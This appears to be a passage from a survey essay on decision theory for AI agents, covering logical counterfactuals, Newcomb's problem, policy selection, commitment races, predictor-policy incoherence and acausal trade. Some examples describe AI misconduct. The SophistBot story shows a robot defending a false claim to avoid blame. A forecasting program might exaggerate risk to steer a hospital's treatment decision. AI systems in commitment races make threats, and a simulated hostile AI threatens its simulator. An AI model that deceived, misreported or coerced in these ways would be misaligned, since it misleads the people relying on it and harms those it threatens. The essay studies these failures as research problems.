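A second reply is to intervene on the computation instead of the mathematical fact. In Taylor's version, which she calls "policy-dependent source code", the agent imagines that its code was a different program, perhaps identical except that it returns another act in this situation. Such a program could exist, so no contradiction arises. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent compare copies of itself, each altered to take a different act. The copy altered to take the $10 gets $10, so the agent makes the right choice.

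The agent still has to decide which alternative program to imagine and which other programs to change with it. In most problems, which program it imagines makes no difference, but it matters when another player reads the code. Suppose two CliqueBots, which cooperate only with programs whose text matches their own, play each other. If one imagines itself with an extra line that makes it cooperate, it will expect the other to detect the change and defect, giving it a payoff of 0, but the unaltered programs actually cooperate and get 3 each. Imagining the same change in both programs avoids this error, but someone then has to specify which programs count as the same, including those that do equivalent calculations in different ways.

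A third reply treats logical counterfactuals as part of a practical model, not as facts about the world. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* recommends forgetting some of what you know about yourself, until several possibilities are consistent with what you still know. In the five-and-ten problem, you could forget that you maximise money and remember only that you take the $5 with some probability *p*. Your expected payoff is then 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 5*p* dollars, which is highest when *p* is zero.

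On this view, whether your choice affects another player's can depend on how you describe the same facts. Suppose you and another player will both choose A. If you learn only that the other player will choose A, you treat their choice as fixed, but if you learn only that they will choose the same as you, you treat it as depending on yours. Both statements are true, and each player could learn a different one.

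Forgetting too much causes other errors. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and afterwards you choose between $1,000 and $2,000 if you took one box, or between nothing and $10 million if you took both. Taking both boxes is better by almost $9 million, but only if you then choose the $10 million. If you have forgotten that you prefer more money, you can't assume you will choose it. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* solves this by comparing policies that cover the choice of boxes and both possible later choices. The paper gives no general rule for what to forget, and a causal reasoner could object that forgetting facts outside your control gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem.

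### Why claims about untaken options are hard to check

The story *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) shows how an agent can defend a false claim about an option it never takes. SophistBot, a robot that launches pizzas through an asteroid belt, guarantees the shortest route. A delivery takes an hour, and the customer sues after simulating another route that would have taken 15 minutes. SophistBot replies that this route would have taken six hours and that, because nobody used it, the answer is a matter of opinion.

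The customer's simulation starts with a map of the asteroids and changes only the velocity of the pizza at launch. SophistBot says the court should instead use a simulation of the whole station, including SophistBot's own programming. Since that programming makes it choose the longer route, no accurate simulation of this kind could show it choosing the shorter one. The court accepts the customer's simulation, which uses the industry's standard method.

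The full simulation would also have been useless for planning. If a robot runs one, its simulated self starts another simulation, which contains another, until the program runs out of memory. A robot therefore has to leave itself out of the model to compare routes.

SophistBot's claim about six hours resembles "if I take the $10, I get nothing" because in both cases the agent avoids the option and so never produces the evidence that would refute the claim. An outsider can check SophistBot's claim using a model without SophistBot, since the flight time depends only on the launch and the asteroids. If the delivery time depended on a copy of SophistBot or on someone predicting its choice, that model would omit the link in dispute. The story's narrator wonders whether one could simulate the whole station and still use the result for planning.

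### What a satisfactory account would have to deliver

A satisfactory account must distinguish true from false claims about acts that the agent won't perform, even if the agent can prove that it won't perform them. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, it should value taking the $10 at $10. The account must also be right about acts that the agent does perform. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* states this as the axiom that if A would happen given B, and B is true, then A is true. The CliqueBot that imagines only its own code changing violates this axiom, because it predicts 0 points for cooperating but gets 3.

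Such conditions don't settle Newcomb's problem, since a causal reasoner who takes both boxes can satisfy them. To support the logical view, an account must also explain which other processes would change along with the agent's output. These should include copies and accurate predictors, but not lesions or termites. Demski's argument about bets would add a stronger condition by requiring the agent's estimates to match its evidential ones. This would rule out taking both boxes when the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction.

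The agent also needs a way to learn which of its estimates are right. Because random experiments can be disastrous, Demski would prefer an agent that experiments only when the information is worth the risk. He hopes to prove that such an agent learns what its actions lead to, if it believes experimenting is safe and gets good feedback. But experiments alone can't settle Newcomb's problem, because someone who takes one box and finds $1,000,000 can't tell whether taking both would have brought $1,001,000 or only $1,000.

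There may be no single correct set of logical counterfactuals to learn. Demski compares the problem to probability theory, which requires a person's beliefs to be consistent but doesn't dictate which beliefs to start with. If counterfactuals work the same way, two agents could both reason correctly and still disagree about what would have happened if one of them had chosen differently.

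## How reasoning about the wrong procedure leads to bad decisions

An agent with a good account of what its choices would lead to must still decide which computation to reason about and how much to reason about it. Here, "attention" means that decision. An agent that attends to the wrong computation can do badly even if every step of its reasoning is valid. For example, the FDT agent that defects against a near-copy describes its own procedure too narrowly. Other agents do badly because they study a predictor too closely, misjudge how they will act later, credit an act with rewards that depend on their whole policy, or try to influence agents that are not modelling them.

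### Simulating the predictor

Suppose you face Newcomb's problem with far more computing power than the predictor, so you can run its calculation and see the forecast before you choose. Whatever the forecast is, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so you take both. The predictor can't simulate you, but it can work out that an agent that reads the forecast first will take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and you get $1,000. An agent that doesn't compute the forecast and predictably takes one box gets $1,000,000.

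Vladimir Slepnev gave a formal model of this problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two versions in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One searches in Peano arithmetic (PA) with no limit on proof length. The other uses ZFC, a stronger system that can prove that PA is sound, but checks only proofs up to a fixed length.

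| Agent | Predictor | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, no limit | ZFC, limited length | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| ZFC, limited length | PA, no limit | One box | $1,000,000 |

An agent with the unlimited search can trace the predictor's limited search to the end, so it learns what is in the box and takes both boxes. The predictor can prove that this will happen. An agent with the limited search can't trace the predictor's calculation, but it can prove that the predictor will forecast one box if and only if the agent takes one box. It therefore proves that taking one box brings $1,000,000, and takes one box. The agent with more computing power does worse because it uses that power to work out the forecast instead of how the forecast depends on its choice.

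A causal reasoner would take both boxes anyway, so the problem mainly affects theories that recommend taking one box. Once an evidential reasoner has calculated the forecast, its choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box. UDT1.1 ignores observations when it chooses a policy, but this agent learns the forecast by calculating it, and UDT1.1 doesn't specify which calculations to finish first.

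A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that the losing agent can't prove the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves it would get nothing by taking one box and can't prove it would get $1,000,000.

### Choosing a policy before you know too much

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (writing as abramdemski, 2017) proposes that the agent use the logical induction market to choose its policy early, before it knows the forecast.

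1. It runs the market for a short time.
2. It uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy, which specifies how to turn later beliefs into an act.
3. It runs the market for much longer and applies the policy to the result.

Suppose the agent can run its market for 1,000,000 steps and the predictor has time for 1,000. If the agent chooses its policy after a number of steps equal to the base-2 logarithm of its total, or about 20, it doesn't yet know the forecast. With sensible early beliefs, it expects the box to be full if its policy is to take one box. The predictor has time to repeat those 20 steps, so it can discover the policy and fill the box. The agent later calculates the forecast, but its policy tells it to take one box anyway, and it gets $1,000,000.

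The best policy depends on how the predictor responds. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box, the agent does best by taking one box just over 95% of the time, which earns it about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent should always take one box.

The early stage has to be long enough for the agent to form sensible beliefs but short enough that it hasn't learned the forecast. After 2,000 steps, the agent in the example could already know the forecast, and the predictor couldn't reproduce its choice of policy. After 20 steps, its beliefs might be almost arbitrary. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing the right moment. His results cover only the agent's long-run behaviour as both stages grow.

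The right moment to choose a policy also differs between problems. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi instead of a coin. If it uses the trillionth digit, the agent can learn a lot of mathematics before it has to choose. If it uses the tenth, the agent has to choose while it knows so little that it also takes seriously many possibilities a little more thought would rule out.

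In another of Demski's examples, a designer runs an agent only if she can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never exist. To see a reason to plant them, it has to choose its policy before it knows that it exists. If the designer has given it axioms about itself, it knows from the start that it exists, so it sees no reason to plant them even when it makes its earliest choice.

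Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that the agent could use even earlier beliefs to decide how to use its early beliefs. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but leave more decisions to a very ignorant first stage. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can't know which information to avoid without already knowing a lot about it. Demski would rather rely on human intuitions about what to disregard. He warns that an AI system could give control to agents we don't think exist if it disregards too much, or miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents if it disregards too little.

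Demski's agent also tries random policies occasionally, so it learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. But he expects it to fail at Troll Bridge, because the early stage eventually becomes powerful enough to find the misleading proof.

### Choosing an equilibrium blindly

Demski later came to doubt that choosing policies early works well when other agents do the same. Many games have several equilibria, and players usually learn from experience which one they are in. Drivers, for example, see which side of the road other people use. Agents that choose their policies before gaining any experience have to guess how the others will respond. Each also gains by choosing before the others, who then have to adapt to its policy, so all of them have a reason to choose while they know very little.

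The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose your payoffs are:

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 2 | 1 |
| You go straight | 4 | −10 |

Each driver can wait and respond to the other, or commit to going straight. Suppose a driver who waits will swerve whatever the other does. If *p* is the probability that the other driver waits, committing is worth 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 10, and waiting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Committing is better when *p* is above 11/13, or about 0.85. If both drivers are 90% sure that the other will wait, each expects 2.6 from committing and 1.9 from waiting, so both commit and get −10.

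In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto uses the game of Chicken to argue that updatelessness involves a trade-off. If you respond to what you learn about the other driver, you can avoid a crash, but they can exploit this by committing first. Ignoring that information prevents this exploitation, but also stops you from correcting a mistaken guess. Even thinking about what the other driver will probably do can weaken your position, because you may become convinced that they have committed and feel compelled to swerve.

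Soto argues that you can't avoid exploitation by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If this decision depends on everything you have learned, other agents can exploit it as before. If it doesn't, you made the decision in advance, when you knew less.

Yudkowsky objected in a comment that an updateless agent never has to fear information. When it learns something, it responds as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning can't disrupt its coordination with other versions of itself. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn whatever it likes, but argued that it must decide in advance which acts may depend on which information, and that agents with different starting beliefs will decide this differently. Yudkowsky's argument therefore explains how an agent can stay consistent with itself, but doesn't show that two updateless agents will make compatible commitments.

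### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) gives this situation its name. It concerns agents that care only about the consequences of their acts, not about how their situation arose. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats when they expect others to give in. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. "Before" refers to what an agent knows, not to clock time, so two agents can both commit first if neither has learned of the other's commitment.

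In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who makes unreasonable demands, but they have different standards for what is reasonable. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

These standards can lead to incompatible demands. Suppose system B can gain up to 10 units as long as system A takes no more than 5, and each further unit for A reduces B's gain by 2 units. Each can gain at most 10. The Nash solution gives A 5 units and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If A has committed to demanding 6.7 and B to demanding 10, no division satisfies both, and they fight even though each thinks it is only resisting a bully.

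Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make careless commitments, because they have an incentive to commit before they have thought the matter through. They would do better as a group if everyone waited, but each does better by committing a little earlier than the rest. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the possible losses are large enough to justify studying them.

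Soto adds that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily, but not copies of itself. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to gain an advantage. He considers it unclear whether agents that stake everything on their early beliefs would last longer than agents that keep adapting. The first kind may be ruined, like gamblers who bet their whole fortune whenever the odds look good, while the second may lose their resources to others that exploit them.

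One proposed remedy is to make incompatible commitments less damaging. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) describes two agents who each commit to taking a share of a pie before seeing the other's commitment. Suppose each demands 51%. Under the proposed rule, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so slightly incompatible demands cause only a small loss.

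The additional half-point penalty discourages greedy demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope that the other had asked for only 30%. If it was wrong, it would still keep 49%, the same as if it had demanded less. But the rule depends on the two demands being close. If both demand a share *d*, each gets 200 − 3*d* per cent, which is 20% when *d* is 60 and nothing when *d* is 67 or more.

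*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers a broader class of remedies called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. They can make conflict less harmful without giving either side more bargaining power or requiring the agents to agree on what is fair. However, an agent that has already made an incompatible commitment may be unable to adopt such a change, so these changes also have to come early.

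### Expecting yourself to fail later

An agent can also make a bad choice because it has a false model of itself. Suppose a plan yields 10 units if you make two later moves correctly and nothing otherwise, while a safe option yields 4. You would make both moves correctly, but you believe, based on your self-model, that the probability of this is only 30%. You therefore value the plan at 3 units, choose the safe option, and get 4 units instead of 10.

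The plan looks better than the safe option only if you think it has more than a 40% chance of success. If the two moves are independent and equally difficult, you must expect to get each one right more than 63% of the time. In longer plans, a smaller error about your chance of getting each move right can have the same effect. If a plan requires ten correct moves and you expect to get each right 90% of the time, you give the whole plan a 35% chance and again choose the safe option. You then get no evidence that your self-model was wrong, like Wyeth's agent that never jumps in to swim.

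*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this failure can arise in a model that learns to predict other agents' behaviour. One can turn such a model into an agent by asking which act is most likely given that the agent succeeds, and then performing that act. The paper uses the term "predictor-policy incoherence" for the mismatch between the later behaviour assumed in the model's predictions and the resulting agent's actual behaviour.

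In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually choose a heart later. So only a third of the winning games start with a diamond, and an agent that copies winning games starts with one only a third of the time. Yet whenever it starts with a diamond, it keeps choosing diamonds and always wins.

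A larger model trained on more of the same games would make the same mistake, because its predictions about the random players are already correct. The remedy is to retrain the model on the agent's own play. In this game, repeating the process gives:

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Agent from their games | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
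| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any finite environment of this kind, provided that the original players sometimes tried every act. They also tested the idea by training a small model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, then having it play to win against a random opponent. Two rounds of retraining raised its average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, though their theory predicts that it disappears only in the limit. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a better self-model caused the improvement.

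A model can also go wrong by treating its own acts as evidence of knowledge it doesn't have. Suppose it learns from an expert trader who buys when she knows that a stock will rise and sells when she knows it will fall. The model sees her trades but not her information, and learns that her trades always make a profit. If it then buys at random, it expects a profit, as though the purchase showed that the stock was about to rise. Buying predicts a profit under the expert's procedure but not under the model's.

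Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, develop the theory further. They distinguish two questions that an agent might ask about an act:

- Will it lead to success if my later choices follow the behaviour I learned from?
- Will it lead to success if I choose later acts in the same way as I am choosing this one?

In one example, a runner can take a ridge path, which always succeeds if she later makes the correct turn and always fails if she doesn't, or a forest path, which succeeds three times in four. If she assumes that she will turn at random, she gives the ridge a one-half chance of success and prefers the forest. If she chooses each path with probability proportional to these chances, she takes the ridge only 40% of the time. But the same rule would always lead her to make the correct turn, so the ridge would in fact always succeed.

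Karwowski and Douglas show that when the results of acts aren't random, retraining on one's own acts is equivalent to two other methods. The first weights success more heavily, which in practice can mean generating several attempts and keeping the best. The second repeatedly changes the reward so that it also reflects how likely the improved agent is to take each act. When results are random, retraining is still equivalent to the second method but can differ from the first.

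Karwowski and Douglas also distinguish coherence from optimality, since an agent can predict its own behaviour correctly and still have a poor policy. But in 140 small, randomly generated environments (at most 122 states each), the two usually improved together. Over four rounds of retraining, the correlation between reward and coherence within each environment averaged 0.978. They haven't tested language models or proposed a substitute for retraining that needs less compute.

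Armstrong's *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* describes an agent whose self-model leaves out an influence on its behaviour. The agent sees a random number before it values an object, and the number affects its valuation, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the agent thinks a mug is worth $10 but offers $10 plus a tenth of the last number it saw. If it expects to offer $10 and then sees the number 50, it offers $15.

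In Armstrong's second version, the agent sometimes knows about the anchoring effect. Whenever it does, it prevents its future self from seeing the number to avoid being influenced. Armstrong takes this as evidence that anchoring is a bias rather than one of the agent's values. A self-model can therefore predict an agent's behaviour poorly and still be a good guide to what the agent wants. But a commenter points out that people change their minds about which of their drives are biases, so the self-model may not give a stable answer.

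### Crediting the act when the reward depends on the policy

Many learning programs estimate how much reward each act brings and favour the act with the highest estimate. This works badly when other agents respond to the program's whole policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on different days. Other drivers don't know which style it is using on a given day, so the trial may favour careful driving. But if the makers then sell many careful cars, other drivers learn that these cars are always careful and start cutting them off.

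In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts 10 units in the opaque box with probability *p*, the agent's own probability of taking only that box. The other box always holds 5 units. For any given *p*, taking one box brings 10*p* on average, while taking both brings 10*p* + 5. But a policy of taking one box with probability *p* brings 5 + 5*p* on average, so the best policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10.

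A program that estimates rewards for separate acts won't learn this. If it starts with *p* at 0.9, it gets 9 on average when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both, so it begins to take both more often. This lowers *p*, which lowers the reward from either act, but taking both always looks better by 5. The program's average reward falls from 9.5 towards 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that it includes only acts that are best given that the agent follows it. The proof assumes that the program increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimated value and that its estimates become accurate. If a policy included an inferior act, the program would eventually rate that act below another and choose it less and less. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so the program can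 never settle on the best policy.

The same result applies to the prisoner's dilemma when the other player uses the program's own policy but makes its own random choices. Defection dominates, so mutual defection is the only ratifiable outcome. A program that settles on it gets 1, when it would have got 3 with a policy of always cooperating.

A program that stops exploring could in principle settle on taking one box, because it would lack accurate estimates for the act it never takes. Bell and colleagues prove only that, in that case, all the acts it continues to take must be equally good. The result also changes if the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. The reward then depends on the act in the ordinary way, so a learning program can discover that taking one box pays more.

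A program might also never settle on any policy. In a version of Death in Damascus where fleeing carries no penalty, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. But a program that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value can't adopt it. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent used the program's own policy and a loss took away ten times as much reward as a win added, programs kept switching the act they chose most often, and stayed with each new one longer than the last. Bell and colleagues suspect that the programs never settle, but haven't proved it.

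Forecasting programs can have a similar problem. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%, and that a certain kind of patient has a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast above 70% is far too high because it leads to extra care, and a forecast of 70% or less is too low because it doesn't. The most accurate forecast the program can make is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without the extra care.

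The hospital could instead ask for separate forecasts with and without the care. But a program rewarded only for accuracy might exaggerate the risk with care so that the hospital withholds it. The 90% outcome is easier to predict than the 20% one, and nobody could check the forecast for the treatment not given. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes scoring several forecasters against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss. This removes their incentive to influence the decision, so the hospital can identify the treatment it prefers.

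The corresponding remedy for Newcomb-like problems is to estimate the value of whole policies. In earlier studies, programs that did this usually learned to choose the best policy among those they considered. Bell and colleagues also mention programs that learn to predict reward from the policy, but don't know how practical these would be. They expect realistic systems to keep the standard methods and add ways to detect and correct these failures, because most of a system's environment usually responds only to its actions.

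### Trying to influence agents that are not modelling you

LessWrong's reference page *Acausal trade* describes two agents that benefit each other by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even though they can't communicate. This works only if each agent's choice depends in some way on the other's. If you help a distant agent that doesn't consider agents like you, and nothing else links its choice to yours, it will do the same whatever you decide, so your help brings you nothing in return.

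The other agent's choice depends on yours through its modelling of you, so you can put a lot of effort into modelling it without strengthening that dependence. It is more useful to look for a calculation that the other agent already takes into account, such as a shared rule for dividing gains, and use that calculation to guide your own choice.

An agent can be linked to you without modelling you. An exact copy is one example, and Oesterheld's argument for cooperating with distant strangers likewise depends on similar reasoning, not mutual prediction. So on the evidential or logical view, before deciding that you have no influence on another agent, you need to consider whether it shares the part of your reasoning that settles the choice, as well as whether it models you.

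The same question arises when an agent wants to avoid someone else's influence. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes a civilisation that simulates a hostile AI system, which then threatens whoever is running the simulation. The threat works only because the civilisation observed the simulation, so the post recommends committing to resist threats before simulating anyone who might make them.

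The author later found a possible flaw in this defence. You might add an exception to your commitment and yield to any agent that bound itself before it could know about the exception. This seems harmless, since no such agent can have bound itself because of the exception, and it saves you from fighting agents that can't back down. But if others reason the same way, agents that bind themselves without thinking do well, and the commitment race starts again.

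The author also came to doubt that an agent is safe from influence just because it hasn't simulated the other one. A complex agent's decisions may be built from simpler calculations, and a much simpler agent might work out some of these. A threat could then work without a full simulation. This could also help the threatened agent, because a simpler agent that can foresee a refusal has less reason to make the threat.

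For current AI systems, this influence is hard to establish. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies cases in which agents influence each other without communication or any other causal action. A related comment argues that for different language models to cooperate successfully in this way, they need other capabilities, possibly quite advanced, as well as willingness. Kundu and colleagues told the models in their experiment how similar the other player was. Without that information, a model would have to work out for itself whether the other player's choice depended on anything like its own.
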